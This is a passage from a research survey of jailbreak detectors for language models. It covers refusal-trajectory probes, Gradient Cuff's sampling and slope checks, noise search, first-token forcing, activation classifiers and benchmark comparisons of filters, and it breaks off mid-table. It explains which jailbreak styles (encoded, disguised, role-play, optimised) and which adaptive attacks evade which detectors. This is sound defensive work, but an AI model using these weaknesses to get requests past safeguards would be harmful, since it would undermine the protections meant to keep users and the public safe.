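In *Tracing the Dynamics of Refusal*, Hu and colleagues used causal tracing to look for the point where refusal begins. This method copies activations from one run of a model into another. For example, the model first processes "How to make a bomb?" and then "How to make a cake?". During the second run, the researchers replace one token's activations, over three neighbouring layers, with those from the first run. If the model refuses to help with the cake, the copied activations were enough to cause a refusal.

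Copying from before the word "bomb" has no effect, since the two prompts are identical up to there. Copying from the word itself has an effect from the early layers on. The effect is strongest in the middle layers of the next token, here the question mark, after which it weakens and then partly recovers at the end of the prompt. This pattern, which Hu and colleagues call the refusal trajectory, held on average over 40 pairs of prompts. In a further test on Llama 3.2 3B, copying from just after the harmful word caused refusals in over 60% of cases at best, compared with about 30% for the final token.

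A detector that reads only the final token therefore gets a weakened signal. These models process text from left to right, so anything added after a harmful request cannot change the activations already computed for the request and can only weaken the signal at later tokens. This argument doesn't cover jailbreaks that reword the request itself, so detectors have to be tested on those.

Hu and colleagues built a detector, SALO, that reads the whole prompt's activations from a band of middle layers. It slides small windows across layers and tokens and keeps the strongest response. When they averaged the responses instead, detection of one kind of jailbreak on Llama fell from 100% to zero, because the signal occupies few positions. They trained SALO on about 5,500 prompts, after filtering out jailbreaks, and set its cut-off at a 10% false positive rate on harmless prompts that look dangerous.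 The test jailbreaks interfered with the start of the answer, added machine-optimised text or used fluent natural language.

| Model | Kind of jailbreak | Resisted by the model alone | Detected by a simple probe | Detected by SALO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | Start of answer | 24.8% | 96.5% | 99.4% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Optimised text | 71.2% | 82.9% | 88.3% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Fluent language | 55.6% | 99.2% | 98.8% |
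| Mistral 7B | Start of answer | 15.0% | 68.1% | 99.4% |
| Mistral 7B | Optimised text | 44.6% | 71.0% | 96.5% |
| Mistral 7B | Fluent language | 3.2% | 32.0% | 98.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Start of answer | 39.8% | 87.3% | 98.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Optimised text | 88.3% | 64.2% | 85.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Fluent language | 54.4% | 98.8% | 100% |

SALO's advantage over the simple probe is large on Mistral and small on Qwen. Hu and colleagues also tested a detector that reads a single direction at the final token, and it caught at most 0.4% of the optimised jailbreaks on Llama and Qwen. That agrees with their theory, but the detector also caught only 13% of plainly worded harmful requests on Llama, so it was a weak baseline.

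On Llama, the model alone resisted more of the optimised jailbreaks than SALO detected. SALO's value there depends on whether it catches the 12% that Llama failed to resist, which can't be determined from the separate resistance and detection rates. A smaller test, with 70 prompts on Qwen, counted how often both safeguards failed on the same prompt. Under the ordinary optimised attack, Qwen gave harmful answers to about a quarter of the prompts, and SALO missed one of these. When the attack also targeted SALO, detection fell from 98.6% to 84.3%, but again only one harmful answer got through. Most changes that hid a request from SALO had also destroyed the request's meaning. The result is encouraging, but the attack put far more weight on evading SALO than on getting a harmful answer, and an attacker who balanced the two differently might do better.

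The evidence suggests that SALO's "refusal trajectory" at least partly reflects whether the model recognizes a request as harmful. SALO's training labels mark prompts as harmful or harmless, regardless of how the model responded. In a short question, the token just after the harmful word is often the last token of the request, which is where Zhao and colleagues found harmfulness represented. Activations copied from that position could cause a refusal by making the model treat the cake as dangerous. SALO also worked about as well on Mistral as on the other two models, although Mistral refused only 65% of plainly worded harmful requests and the others refused at least 97%. If SALO does partly detect harmfulness, it depends less on successful safety training than the term "refusal trajectory" implies.

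### Traces in models that do not refuse

Kadali and Papalexakis (2026), in *Jailbreaking Leaves a Trace*, tested whether jailbreaks are detectable in models with no refusals to suppress. Their eight models included three trained only to predict text, three trained to follow instructions, and a version of Llama 3.1 8B with its refusals removed. The eighth, Mamba, has a different architecture. For each layer, they compressed the activations into 20 numbers per prompt and trained a small classifier on them. These classifiers separated jailbreaks from harmless prompts well in all eight models, often from the early layers. So some of the internal differences between jailbreaks and harmless prompts must be independent of refusal.

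The trace may also be independent of harm. The jailbreaks were mostly role-play scenarios and instructions to ignore the rules, which differ from everyday requests whatever their purpose. A classifier could do well by recognising that style, a problem the OLMo study warns about. The test included no machine-optimised jailbreaks, so it doesn't show whether the trace remains without that style.

Kadali and Papalexakis then used the signal to intervene in the stripped Llama. The system skipped any layer whose activations looked at least 70% likely to come from a jailbreak. Of 100 jailbreaks, 78 produced no harmful answer, and 94 of 100 harmless prompts still got a normal answer. The 78 include garbled answers, and some of those jailbreaks might have failed anyway. Most of the 22 that succeeded used personas or role-play, even though such prompts were common in the training data. This method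 would be inadequate as the only replacement for refusals, but it shows that a detector can still use a model's internals after its refusals have been removed.

### What the model never registers

Hu and colleagues expect SALO to miss encoded requests that the model doesn't decode, though they give no figures. A model that can't decode a request can't give much useful help with it. Requests are more dangerous when the model can interpret them well enough to answer but doesn't detect the harm, as in Wei and colleagues' mismatched generalization.

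In a study by Chua and colleagues, disguised requests obtained harmful answers 35% of the time from Llama 3.1 8B and 42% from Qwen2.5 7B, and the models' activations for these prompts looked much like those for harmless ones. The researchers then trained both models to link their internal signals for harm and refusal, so that detecting harm would lead to refusal. Average success over four kinds of attack fell from 43% to 9% on Llama and from 63% to 13% on Qwen, without a general rise in over-refusal. Success with disguised requests fell only to 29% and 34%, because these prompts produced little harm signal to link to refusal. The method worked better on Llama 3.1 70B, where success with disguised requests fell from 69% to 24%, so larger models may detect more of the harm. The study did not test attackers who knew about the training.

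These results suggest that how often a detector fails on the same requests as the model depends on the jailbreak. If a jailbreak suppresses refusal but leaves the harm signal, a probe for harm can catch harmful requests that the model answers, but a probe for refusal is likely to miss them. If the harm signal is also missing, both probes are likely to miss these requests, however accurate they are on others.

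The same holds for requests that the developer forbids but the model has not learned to treat as harmful. In the attack on both Qwen and SALO, the one harmful answer that got past them was a review of a product the reviewer had never used. Hu and colleagues say SALO missed it because the model itself did not resist, and they note that SALO does not impose an outside moral standard. For encoded requests, they recommend decoding the input first or adding an external filter, which can judge the text without relying on what the protected model has detected.

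## Tests of detectors that use the model's own refusal

Jailbreaks often leave a model with some tendency to refuse, and since 2024 researchers have tried several ways of using that tendency to decide whether to block a request. They have sampled repeated answers, altered the prompt, set the first word of the answer, and read the model's activations. These methods differ greatly in how much computation they need and how much they depend on the model's safety training.

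### Gradient Cuff, step by step

Gradient Cuff, from 2024, is the oldest of these designs and the easiest to follow. Hu and colleagues start from the probability p(x) that the model refuses a prompt x, and define the refusal loss as

φ(x) = 1 − p(x)

The detector estimates the chance that a single answer is not a refusal as f(x), the share of N sampled answers that contain no stock refusal phrase.

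The first check blocks the prompt if f is below 0.5. This works like a majority vote, so it exaggerates whatever tendency the model already has. With ten answers, the check blocks a prompt only if at least six are refusals. If the model refuses a prompt 70% of the time, the check blocks it 85% of the time, but if the model refuses it 30% of the time, the check blocks it only 5% of the time. The first check therefore rarely blocks the jailbreaks that work best.

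The second check measures how fast f changes when the prompt changes slightly. Words can't change slightly, but their embeddings can. These are the lists of numbers that represent each token at the model's input. The detector draws a random vector u, scales it by a small number μ, adds the result to every token's embedding, and estimates f again from N new answers. It does this P times and combines the results:

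g = (1/P) Σ [(f(x + μuᵢ) − f(x)) / μ] uᵢ

Each random direction counts in proportion to how much f changed along it. The length of g is the estimated slope, and the detector blocks the prompt if the slope exceeds a threshold t. (The paper prints the formula without the division by P, but its published slopes fit the version with it.)

Hu and colleagues used N = P = 10 and μ = 0.02. In Llama 2 7B, an embedding has 4,096 numbers, so each random vector is about √4,096 = 64 long, and ten of them are almost at right angles to each other. The slope is therefore roughly

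(64 ÷ (10 × 0.02)) × √(sum of squared changes in f) = 320 × √(sum of squared changes in f)

In a hypothetical case, the model refuses a nerve agent jailbreak in two answers out of ten, so f is 0.8 and the decision depends on the slope. For six of the ten altered versions, the model refuses eight times out of ten, so f falls by 0.6. For the other four, f stays the same. The squared changes add up to 6 × 0.36 = 2.16, which gives a slope of 320 × √2.16, or about 470. This is above 429, one threshold that Hu and colleagues report for Llama 2, so the detector blocks the prompt. If the question about killing a python process draws no refusals at first and a single refusal in one altered version, its slope is 320 × 0.1 = 32, far below the threshold, and the detector lets it through.

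The jailbreak took 110 answers, 10 for the first check and 100 for the second. The python question took the same 110, plus one for the user to read. A prompt that fails the first check needs only 10, so harmless requests need the most answers. Hu and colleagues report that ten times as many queries took only 1.3 times as long when run in parallel.

The developer needs harmless prompts but no jailbreaks to set the threshold, t. Suppose the developer has 1,000 harmless prompts and will accept blocking 5% of them, or 50. If the first check blocks 12, the second can block 38 more, so the developer sets t to the 39th steepest slope among the remaining prompts. Hu and colleagues took their prompts from Chatbot Arena, a public site where people compare chatbots.

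### A well-trained model and a weakly trained one

Hu and colleagues tested the detector on Llama 2 7B Chat, which refuses readily, and on Vicuna 7B, which was fine-tuned from Llama 2 on about 70,000 user conversations with chatbots. They turned 100 harmful instructions into six kinds of jailbreak for each model. The table gives the percentage of jailbreaks that either the detector or the model refused when at most 5% of harmless prompts could be refused. It also gives results for Meta's Llama Guard 2 on the same prompts.

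| Kind of prompt | Llama 2: Gradient Cuff | Llama 2: Llama Guard 2 | Vicuna: Gradient Cuff | Vicuna: Llama Guard 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimised text | 98.8 | 86.0 | 89.2 | 73.0 |
| Optimised fluent prompts | 84.2 | 96.0 | 49.2 | 83.0 |
| Rewritten by a model, first method | 77.0 | 78.0 | 69.4 | 73.0 |
| Rewritten by a model, second method | 95.0 | 94.0 | 57.0 | 88.0 |
| Encoded requests | 80.2 | 4.0 | 100.0 | 49.0 |
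| Translated requests | 94.6 | 98.0 | 81.1 | 97.5 |
| Average of the six | 88.3 | 76.0 | 74.3 | 77.3 |
| Harmless prompts | 2.2 | 4.0 | 3.4 | 4.0 |

On average, Gradient Cuff clearly beats the guard on Llama 2 and roughly ties with it on Vicuna, but the encoded requests distort the comparison. A model that replies "I'm sorry, I don't understand" also uses a refusal phrase, so a high score on those requests may reflect the model's confusion. Without them, the two detectors tie at 90% on Llama 2, and the guard leads by 83% to 69% on Vicuna. This is roughly what we would expect if refusal-based detectors, unlike external classifiers, need the model to have good safety training.

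The first check depends more on safety training than the second. With the first check alone, the system refused 69.8% of jailbreaks on Llama 2 but only 29.6% on Vicuna, which had refused about 23% without any detector. Adding the second check, which uses the slope, raised the refusal rate by 19 percentage points on Llama 2 and 45 on Vicuna. Apparently a model with weak safety training can answer a jailbreak nearly every time and still refuse slightly altered versions of it.

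These percentages count any answer without a refusal phrase as a success for the attacker. When Hu and colleagues had GPT-4 judge whether the answers were harmful, the detector lowered attack success from 16.2% to 2.8% on Llama 2 and from 46.4% to 13.0% on Vicuna. It thus prevented 83% of Llama 2's harmful answers and 72% of Vicuna's. The two reductions are closer than the refusal-phrase counts suggest, but Vicuna with the detector was still almost as easy to jailbreak as Llama 2 without it.

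If a model never refused, f would always be 1 and its slope would always be zero, so Gradient Cuff can't replace built-in refusals.

Attackers who adapted to the detector cut the refusal rate for one kind of jailbreak on Vicuna from 69% to 36%, but the rate changed by about five percentage points or less for five other combinations of model and attack.

### Adding a safety prompt

A developer can also make a model refuse more often by adding instructions to the prompt. Hu and colleagues combined Gradient Cuff with Self-Reminder, which surrounds the user's request with text telling the model to answer responsibly. They set the limit on refusals of harmless prompts to match the refusal rate of Self-Reminder alone on those prompts.

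| Safeguard | Llama 2: jailbreaks refused | Llama 2: harmless refused | Vicuna: jailbreaks refused | Vicuna: harmless refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-Reminder | 82.0% | 13.4% | 47.2% | 3.4% |
| Both | 92.0% | 12.6% | 63.7% | 4.4% |
| Gradient Cuff | 96.8% | 7.0% | 66.5% | 2.6% |

Adding Gradient Cuff to Self-Reminder improves on Self-Reminder alone, but Gradient Cuff does better by itself on both models. The reminder probably makes the model refuse more harmless prompts, which fail the first check and use up the limit on false positives. The slope check, which catches most attacks on a weak model, can then flag fewer prompts. A model that refuses more often therefore doesn't necessarily make detection more accurate.

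### Later tests of Gradient Cuff

Gradient Cuff did less well when two later teams compared it with their own detectors. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *SelfGrader*, ran it on Llama 3 8B Instruct against six sets of jailbreaks. It missed 7.7% of the attempts, and attack success fell from 10.0% to 2.4%. But it added nearly 40 seconds per request to a model that normally answered in under one second, and it had high false positive rates on several sets of harmless prompts.

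In *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) measured the chance that a detector scores a random jailbreak above a random harmless prompt, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. Averaged over ten kinds of jailbreak, Gradient Cuff reached 0.65 on Llama 2, 0.67 on Vicuna, 0.60 on Mistral 7B and 0.43 on Llama 3 8B. These results are hard to reconcile with another test in the same paper, where Gradient Cuff caught 90% of one kind of jailbreak with 5% false positives. The difference may partly arise because the measure requires a single score, while Gradient Cuff uses two checks. A prompt that the model always refuses has a slope of zero, so ranking by slope alone would place it among the harmless prompts.

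The second test also included harmless prompts that look dangerous, and on these the false positive rate rose from 5% to 12%. This increase fits the detector's design, since a model that is close to refusing such prompts will sometimes refuse them or their altered versions.

SelfGrader itself avoids counting refusals. The protected model grades each request from 0 to 100, once for how malicious it is and once for how benign. The detector doesn't wait for a written grade. It takes the probabilities that the model gives to each possible number and computes their weighted average. It then combines the two grades:

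score = ½ × malicious + ½ × (100 − benign)

The detector blocks any request that scores above 50. For example, a request with a malicious grade of 80 and a benign grade of 10 scores 85. On Llama 3, the detector let through 2.5% of jailbreaks, with a false positive rate of 1.9% and a delay of 0.77 seconds.

The method takes little compute because it needs only the first token of each grade. The developer still had to supply much of the standard for grading, by including examples of requests with suitable grades in the prompt. When Zhang, Hu and colleagues removed those examples, 70% of jailbreaks got past the detector.

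### Bringing out a refusal with noise

Lin, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Re-Triggering Safeguards within LLMs for Jailbreak Detection*, change the prompt slightly, as Gradient Cuff does, but they look for a refusal instead of measuring a slope. They treat a single refusal as proof of a jailbreak. They reason that attackers usually need many attempts to find a prompt that works, so working jailbreaks must be rare and surrounded by prompts that the model would refuse. A small change to a jailbreak should therefore trigger a refusal, which should not happen with a harmless prompt because similar prompts are not refused.

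Lin and colleagues added noise of widely varying strength to one number in the embedding of one token, often the last. Weak noise mostly had no effect, and strong noise produced gibberish. In between, the strengths that led to a refusal were mixed with others that changed nothing, so the detector has to search for one that works.

To speed up the search, Lin and colleagues collected about 1,000 cases in which noise had worked. In many of them, the disturbed embedding had moved close to one of a few tokens. On Llama 2, three fragments ("oH", "wohl" and "irement") accounted for 90% of such cases. The detector therefore first moves the embedding towards each of these anchor tokens in four steps. If no refusal appears, it tries random strengths, up to a fixed number of attempts.

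The researchers tested it only on jailbreaks that had already worked. For four of the five kinds of jailbreak, it caught between 87% and 100% across Vicuna 13B, Llama 2 7B and Qwen2.5 7B. For the fifth and strongest kind, it caught 65% on Vicuna, 68% on Llama 2 and 52% on Qwen. Weak safety training made less difference than with Gradient Cuff's first check. It had more effect on the number of tries, which averaged about 3 on Llama 2, 11 on Vicuna and 18 on Qwen.

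The false positive rate was at most 2% on two sets of ordinary instructions. Among the external classifiers, Llama Guard 3 also had few false positives but caught only 18% to 49% of the strongest jailbreaks. GuardReasoner, which generates reasoning before its verdict, caught 65% to 76% but blocked 24% of the harmless prompts in one set and 38% in the other.

I would expect more false positives on harmless requests that look dangerous, which these two sets were not designed to contain.

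One refusal is enough to block a request, so the risk of blocking a harmless question grows with each altered version the search tries. If each version had a 1% chance of drawing a refusal, the chance of at least one refusal in 50 independent tries would be about 40%.

The search also takes the most computation on harmless requests, because the detector can pass one only after using up all its tries, while a jailbreak may draw a refusal on the third. Lin and colleagues found that detection reached about 90% of jailbreaks with 50 tries and rose further with 300. Fifty tries is still fewer model calls than Gradient Cuff needs, and since a refusal usually shows in the first few words, each call could presumably be short.

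The detector can also run without access to the protected model's internals. Lin and colleagues ran the search on an open model, converted the disturbed embeddings back into words and sent the altered prompts to closed models. If a closed model refused any of them, they classified the original prompt as a jailbreak. This caught 56% to 71% of successful jailbreaks on GPT-4.1 and 76% to 83% on Gemini 2.5, but only 18% to 33% when they sent a single altered prompt. When attackers adapted to the original version of the detector, attack success with the strongest method rose by one to seven percentage points.

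### Starting the answer the way a refusal starts

If safety training mostly affects the first few words of an answer, a developer can set the first word and let the training do the rest. *Decoding One Safety Trigger Token for Balancing Safety and Usability* proposes this under the name D-STT. The developer collects refusals from the model, uses GPT-4 to discard any that don't properly refuse, and counts how often each token comes first:

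P(y) = (number of refusals that start with y) ÷ (number of refusals)

For Llama 2, the first token of a refusal was "I" in 87.5% of cases, "As" in 8.3% and "It" in 4.2%. For Qwen2.5 and Gemma 2, the first token was always "I". The system then draws the first token of every answer from this distribution, and the model writes the rest as usual.

This applies to harmless requests too. After "I", the model can continue with "cannot help with that" or with "can show you how to stop the process". If a jailbreak depends on the model opening with enthusiastic agreement, the different opening prevents that, and the model can still refuse. D-STT is not strictly a detector, since it never classifies a request and gives the developer no flags to log. It is included here because it relies completely on trained refusals.

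The average attack success rate across eight kinds of jailbreak fell from 11% to 1% on Llama 2, from 79% to 8% on Vicuna and from 51% to 15% on Qwen2.5. The paper measured this by counting refusal phrases, but two people also read 50 of the answers counted as harmless for each model and found none that turned harmful later. Jailbreaks that disguise the request as part of another task still succeeded 46% of the time on Vicuna and 38% on Qwen2.5. Setting the first word can't help much if the model doesn't detect the disguised request.

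D-STT needs no extra model calls and adds only 2% to Llama 2's response time. Its effect on harmless requests is mostly small, but less uniform than the paper suggests. On harmless prompts written to look dangerous, refusals rose from 41.2% to 42.4% on Llama 2, but from 12.0% to 20.8% on Gemma 2. Qwen2.5's score fell from 72% to 63% on a programming test but did not change in mathematics. D-STT also makes every answer start with "I", so developers have to strip the opening when another program expects only code or data.

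### A refusal signal and a second signal

*AlignTree* (Goren, Katz and Wolf, 2026) reads the model's activations while the model processes the prompt, and needs neither extra answers nor a forced opening. At every layer, it measures how far the last token's activations point along the refusal direction.

The second signal comes from support vector machines, small classifiers that can draw a curved boundary between two groups. Goren and colleagues train one for every layer at each of eight token positions, using prompts labelled harmful or harmless. For a model with 32 layers, they train 256 and keep the 16 most accurate. The outputs of these 16 and the 32 refusal measurements give each prompt 48 numbers. A random forest combines them into one score by averaging the results of 50 small decision trees.

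The developer picks the cut-off that maximises

F = (1 + β²) × precision × recall ÷ (β² × precision + recall)

Precision is the share of blocked prompts that are harmful, and recall is another name for the detection rate. With β = 0.2, precision counts for much more than recall, which favours not blocking harmless users over catching every attack. A detector with 99% precision and 70% recall scores 0.97, while one with 90% precision and 95% recall scores 0.90.

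Goren and colleagues also trained the forest on the refusal signal alone and on the second signal alone. The table gives attack success rates for requests to write malware and for prompts that tell the model to ignore its instructions.

| Model and attack | No detector | Refusal signal | Second signal | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B, malware | 91% | 89% | 33% | 4% |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B, ignore instructions | 50% | 52% | 46% | 41% |
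| Llama 3.1 8B, malware | 9% | 5% | 2% | 5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, ignore instructions | 43% | 44% | 20% | 18% |
| Gemma 3 12B, malware | 24% | 21% | 26% | 10% |
| Gemma 3 12B, ignore instructions | 50% | 54% | 37% | 40% |

The refusal signal alone hardly improved on the model's own refusals, which makes sense because a model with a strong refusal signal will usually refuse anyway. The second signal, which was trained on labels for harm regardless of how the model would have answered, helped more. Adding the refusal signal to it still helped considerably with malware requests on Qwen and Gemma, but made little difference on Llama. These results support using refusal as one signal among several.

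AlignTree refused at most 5% of prompts in each of four sets of commonsense questions, about as many as the models refused without it. Such questions are easy to recognise as harmless, so they are a poor test of over-refusal on sensitive subjects. AlignTree added little running time compared with other defences.

### Following a request through every layer

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues found in their tests that detectors relying on one fixed layer or a refusal vector were vulnerable to attackers who knew about them, as was the gradient-based detector GradSafe. They propose Manifold Trajectory Kinetics, which follows a request through all the layers and compares it with known prompts at each one. SALO, the detector from *Tracing the Dynamics of Refusal*, also reads a range of layers but looks for a local pattern.

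The developer first collects 800 harmless and 800 harmful prompts, with no jailbreaks among them, and records the activations of each prompt's last token at every layer. When a new request arrives, the detector ranks the 1,600 prompts from nearest to farthest by how close their activations are to those of the request. It then averages the ranks of the ten nearest harmless prompts. If these are the ten nearest prompts overall, the average is 5.5. If twenty harmful prompts are closer than any harmless one, the ten rank 21st to 30th at best, so the average is at least 25.5.

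Repeating this at each layer of a 32-layer model gives a list of 32 numbers. For a harmless request, the numbers tend to stay low across layers. A jailbreak tends to be close to harmful prompts in some layers and closer to harmless ones in later layers, as the model shifts towards answering. An isolation forest measures how easily random splits separate one case from the rest. The developer trains it on lists from harmless requests so that it flags unusual lists, and sets the cut-off to flag, say, 5% of harmless requests.

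On a measure where random guessing scores 0.5, the detector averaged between 0.92 and 0.95 on each of four models, and it was the best of eight detectors in 31 of 40 combinations of model and jailbreak. In another test, it caught 95% of jailbreaks and wrongly flagged only 2% of harmless prompts that look dangerous. It had some advantage in this test because 200 of the 800 harmless examples it was given came from the same benchmark. But giving other detectors similar examples generally lowered their detection rates as well as their false positive rates.

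The detector still caught 76% of attempts on Llama 2 and 85% on Vicuna when attackers knew about it. It uses the order of the distances instead of their exact values, so the attackers could only target an approximation of it. A better approximation might let more attacks through. Results also vary with the collection of known prompts. With 200 prompts of each kind instead of 800, the average score over three types of jailbreak fell from 0.94 to 0.84.

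### What a developer gains and pays

The main advantage of using the model's own refusals is that safety training has already taught the model much of what to refuse. Gradient Cuff needs no guard model and no examples of attacks. If the developer trains the model to refuse a new subject, the detector starts to respond to that subject too, whereas an external classifier would need separate training to match the new policy. The false positive rate is low on everyday requests, but there is much less evidence for harmless requests that look dangerous.

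The newer designs remove different costs:

| Design | Extra work for a harmless request | Access needed | Preparation for each model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient Cuff | 110 answers | Embeddings | A threshold from harmless prompts |
| SelfGrader | Two one-token grades | Token probabilities | Graded examples of the policy |
| Noise search | All tries, such as 50 | Embeddings, or a stand-in model | About 30 GPU-hours to find anchor tokens |
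| D-STT | Almost none | Control of the first token | A set of refusals |
| AlignTree | Reading activations | Activations | New classifiers and labelled prompts |
| Manifold Trajectory Kinetics | Reading activations and comparing prompts | Activations at every layer | New recordings of known prompts |

The problem of too many model calls, which made Gradient Cuff impractical for many uses, is therefore largely solved. Outsiders still face the problem of needing access to a model's internals, which Wang and colleagues list as a limit of Gradient Cuff. Only the noise search has a version tested on closed models, and that version catches fewer jailbreaks.

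Detectors that use a model's own refusal are hard to make independent of that model. Some of the preparation carries over within a model family. Anchor tokens from Qwen2.5 defended the newer Qwen3 8B with an 87% success rate. But Goren and colleagues acknowledge that AlignTree needs a new classifier for each model and that its effectiveness depends heavily on the model's existing safety training. If further training weakens the refusals, detectors that rely on them will probably weaken too.

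Missed jailbreaks have been the most persistent problem with these detectors. AlignTree and Manifold Trajectory Kinetics miss fewer by using evidence of harm alongside or instead of refusal, but they can still miss jailbreaks that the protected model doesn't detect as harmful. Llama Guard 2, which doesn't depend on the protected model, caught many of the fluent jailbreaks that Vicuna answered.

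## Benchmark tests of models and filters together

Tests of a single detector often don't show how much it adds to the model's own refusals. Benchmarks that run several detectors on the same jailbreaks usually also test the model without a detector, so they can help show how much the detectors and the model's refusals overlap.

### Six filters and ten kinds of jailbreak

In a December 2025 study, published in *Findings of the ACL* the following July, Xin and colleagues merged five public collections of harmful requests and removed near-duplicates. This left 417 requests in ten categories of misuse. Each has a harmless counterpart. For example, a request for a bomb-making tutorial is paired with a request about how bomb technology has evolved. The researchers used ten attack methods to turn the harmful requests into jailbreaks for GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o and five open models.

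Four of the six filters are external classifiers: OpenAI's moderation service, Meta's Llama Guard and Prompt Guard, and InjecGuard. The fifth is OpenAI's o3, a general reasoning model used as a judge. The sixth, GradSafe, reads a model's gradients. The table shows how often each filter flagged the original requests, before they were turned into jailbreaks.

| Filter | Harmful requests flagged | Harmless counterparts flagged | Seconds per sample |
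|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI moderation | 77% | 5% | 0.46 |
| Llama Guard | 96% | 6% | 0.03 |
| Prompt Guard | 100% | 100% | 0.22 |
| InjecGuard | 47% | 6% | 0.03 |
| GradSafe | 97% | 12% | 41 |
| o3 | 99% | 14% | 7 |

The main finding is that at least one filter detects nearly every kind of jailbreak. Prompt Guard's results don't support this, because it also flagged every harmless request, so the finding depends mostly on o3, which let through at most 9% of attempts for any combination of attack and model. But o3 costs about one US cent per sample, and it blocked one in seven of the harmless counterparts, though it would probably block a smaller share of everyday requests. Llama Guard is much cheaper and had the best overall accuracy on the original requests, but it let through up to 48% of the jailbreaks, depending on the attack and the model.

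Xin and colleagues also point out that most of these attacks were not designed to get past filters. The results therefore come from an easier test of the filters than an adaptive attack would be.

### Attack success and filter passes

Xin and colleagues define success against the filter and the model together, but their main tables report its two parts separately. One column gives a, the share of attempts that succeed without a filter. Another gives b, the share that pass the filter at both the prompt and the answer. The joint rate must then lie between

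max(0, a + b − 1) and min(a, b)

The range of possible success rates against the model and filter together is sometimes narrow enough to be useful. One kind of disguised request succeeded 90% of the time on GPT-4 Turbo, and OpenAI's moderation service let 32% of the attempts through. Between 22% and 32% must have succeeded against both, so the filter stopped most of the successful jailbreaks. On Llama 3.1 8B, encoded requests succeeded 38% of the time and Llama Guard let 20% through. The joint rate could be anything from 0% to 20%, so the filter may have stopped every successful jailbreak or only about half of them.

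The pass rate also includes attempts the model refused. One kind of jailbreak never succeeded on Qwen2.5 7B, yet OpenAI's service passed 27% of these attempts. In those cases, the service failed to flag the harmful prompt and then correctly passed the model's harmless answer.

A model that refuses more often gives an output filter fewer harmful answers to flag, which raises the pass rate even if the successful jailbreaks are no harder to detect. This casts doubt on Xin and colleagues' suggestion, based on higher pass rates for the two Llama models, that jailbreaks that work on those models are stealthier than others.

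For Mistral 7B, the researchers did plot how often attack success coincided with detection of the prompt. Mistral complied with 94% to 99% of attempts under four of the attacks, so its joint rate is close to the filter's pass rate. A plot like this would be more informative for a model that refuses most attempts. Some published figures also contradict each other. GradSafe checks only the prompt, so its detection and pass rates should add up to 100%, but for one attack on Llama 3.1 they are 75% and 34%.

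### How GradSafe works and what it misses

GradSafe detects harmful prompts with a calculation normally used to update a model during training. It pairs the user's prompt with a compliant answer that starts with "Sure" and, without changing the model's weights, computes the gradient, which measures how a small change to each weight would affect the probability of that answer. Harmful prompts tend to produce similar gradients for certain "safety-critical" weights, so GradSafe flags a prompt if its gradient for those weights is similar enough to a reference gradient from known harmful prompts.

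With only two such weights, the reference might be (3, 4). A prompt's gradient of (6, 8) points in the same direction and has a cosine similarity of 1, while a gradient of (4, −3) is at right angles to the reference and has a similarity of 0. The method presumably works because agreeing to a harmful request would require changes to the weights that safety training had adjusted.

The next table gives the share of jailbreak prompts that four filters detected when the target was GPT-4o. It leaves out checks on the answer, which GradSafe can't do.

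| Kind of jailbreak | Success on GPT-4o without a filter | GradSafe | OpenAI moderation | Llama Guard | o3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encoded requests | 71% | 0% | 10% | 39% | 97% |
| Disguised as another task | 76% | 3% | 29% | 90% | 97% |
| Divided requests | 36% | 10% | 48% | 66% | 96% |
| Fictional scenes | 5% | 15% | 73% | 88% | 99% |
| Rewritten by a model | 41% | 79% | 64% | 63% | 97% |
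| Gradual conversations | 43% | 97% | 76% | 95% | 98% |

GradSafe works extremely well on gradual conversations but is nearly useless on the first four kinds. Xin and colleagues attribute this to its reliance on a meaningful question followed by an answer that starts with "Sure". External classifiers did better on those four, but OpenAI's service still missed 90% of encoded requests, so detectors that don't use gradients can have this weakness too.

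GPT-4o answered most of the encoded and disguised requests, and GradSafe also did poorly on them. But GradSafe missed most of the fictional scenes too, which GPT-4o almost always resisted. OpenAI doesn't give outsiders access to GPT-4o's gradients, so the researchers must have run GradSafe on some other model. They probably used the same one throughout, because GradSafe's detection rate for fictional scenes is exactly 15% for Llama 3.1, Qwen2.5, Vicuna and both GPT-4 models. If so, the study tested GradSafe as an external detector, and its results can't show whether GradSafe fails together with the model it protects.

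### Which successful jailbreaks a detector stops

The survey by Wang and colleagues is better suited to this question. They tested guardrails on Llama 3 8B and on Vicuna 13B, which has less thorough safety training, and applied methods such as GradSafe to the protected model itself. They report the share of jailbreaks that pass each guardrail and the share that succeed against the guardrail and model together. GPT-4o scored the answers from 1 to 5, and only a 5 counted as a success.

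The most useful results come from testing the same 1,000 human-written jailbreaks on both models. Without a guardrail, 7.8% succeeded on Llama 3 and 47.4% on Vicuna. The table shows the percentage of the prompts that each detector blocked and the percentage by which it reduced successful attacks. The two would be about equal if the detector's misses were independent of the model's failures.

| Detector | Llama 3: prompts blocked | Llama 3: fall in successes | Vicuna: prompts blocked | Vicuna: fall in successes |
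|---|---|---|---|---|
| GradSafe | 40% | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| Llama Guard | 44% | 21% | 44% | 59% |
| SelfDefend | 72% | 72% | 71% | 88% |
| Gradient Cuff | 94% | 79% | 65% | 59% |
| WildGuard | 97% | 95% | 97% | 99% |
| GuardReasoner | 99% | 100% | 99% | 100% |

GradSafe blocked about 400 of the 1,000 prompts on Llama 3, but the number of successful jailbreaks fell only from 78 to 77. If its failures had been independent of Llama 3's, it would have stopped about 31 of the 78. Llama 3 would have refused almost all of the blocked prompts anyway, and GradSafe missed nearly every jailbreak that the model missed. On Vicuna, GradSafe blocked almost nothing, which Wang and colleagues attribute to that model's weaker safety training.

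Llama Guard reads only the prompt text here, so it blocked the same 44% of prompts for both models. This removed 59% of the successful jailbreaks on Vicuna but only 21% on Llama 3. The correlation r in the earlier formula for joint failure is about 0.14 with Llama 3 and about −0.29 with Vicuna. A detector's value therefore depends on which model it protects, even when its error rate stays the same. Llama 3 had already learned to refuse many of the prompts that Llama Guard recognises. The negative correlation with Vicuna may arise because blatant requests are easy to flag and also get the most harmful answers from a model that seldom refuses.

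The survey also comes close to testing whether a detector can replace safety training. Averaged over eight of its nine kinds of attack, the success rates were:

| Safeguard | Llama 3 | Vicuna |
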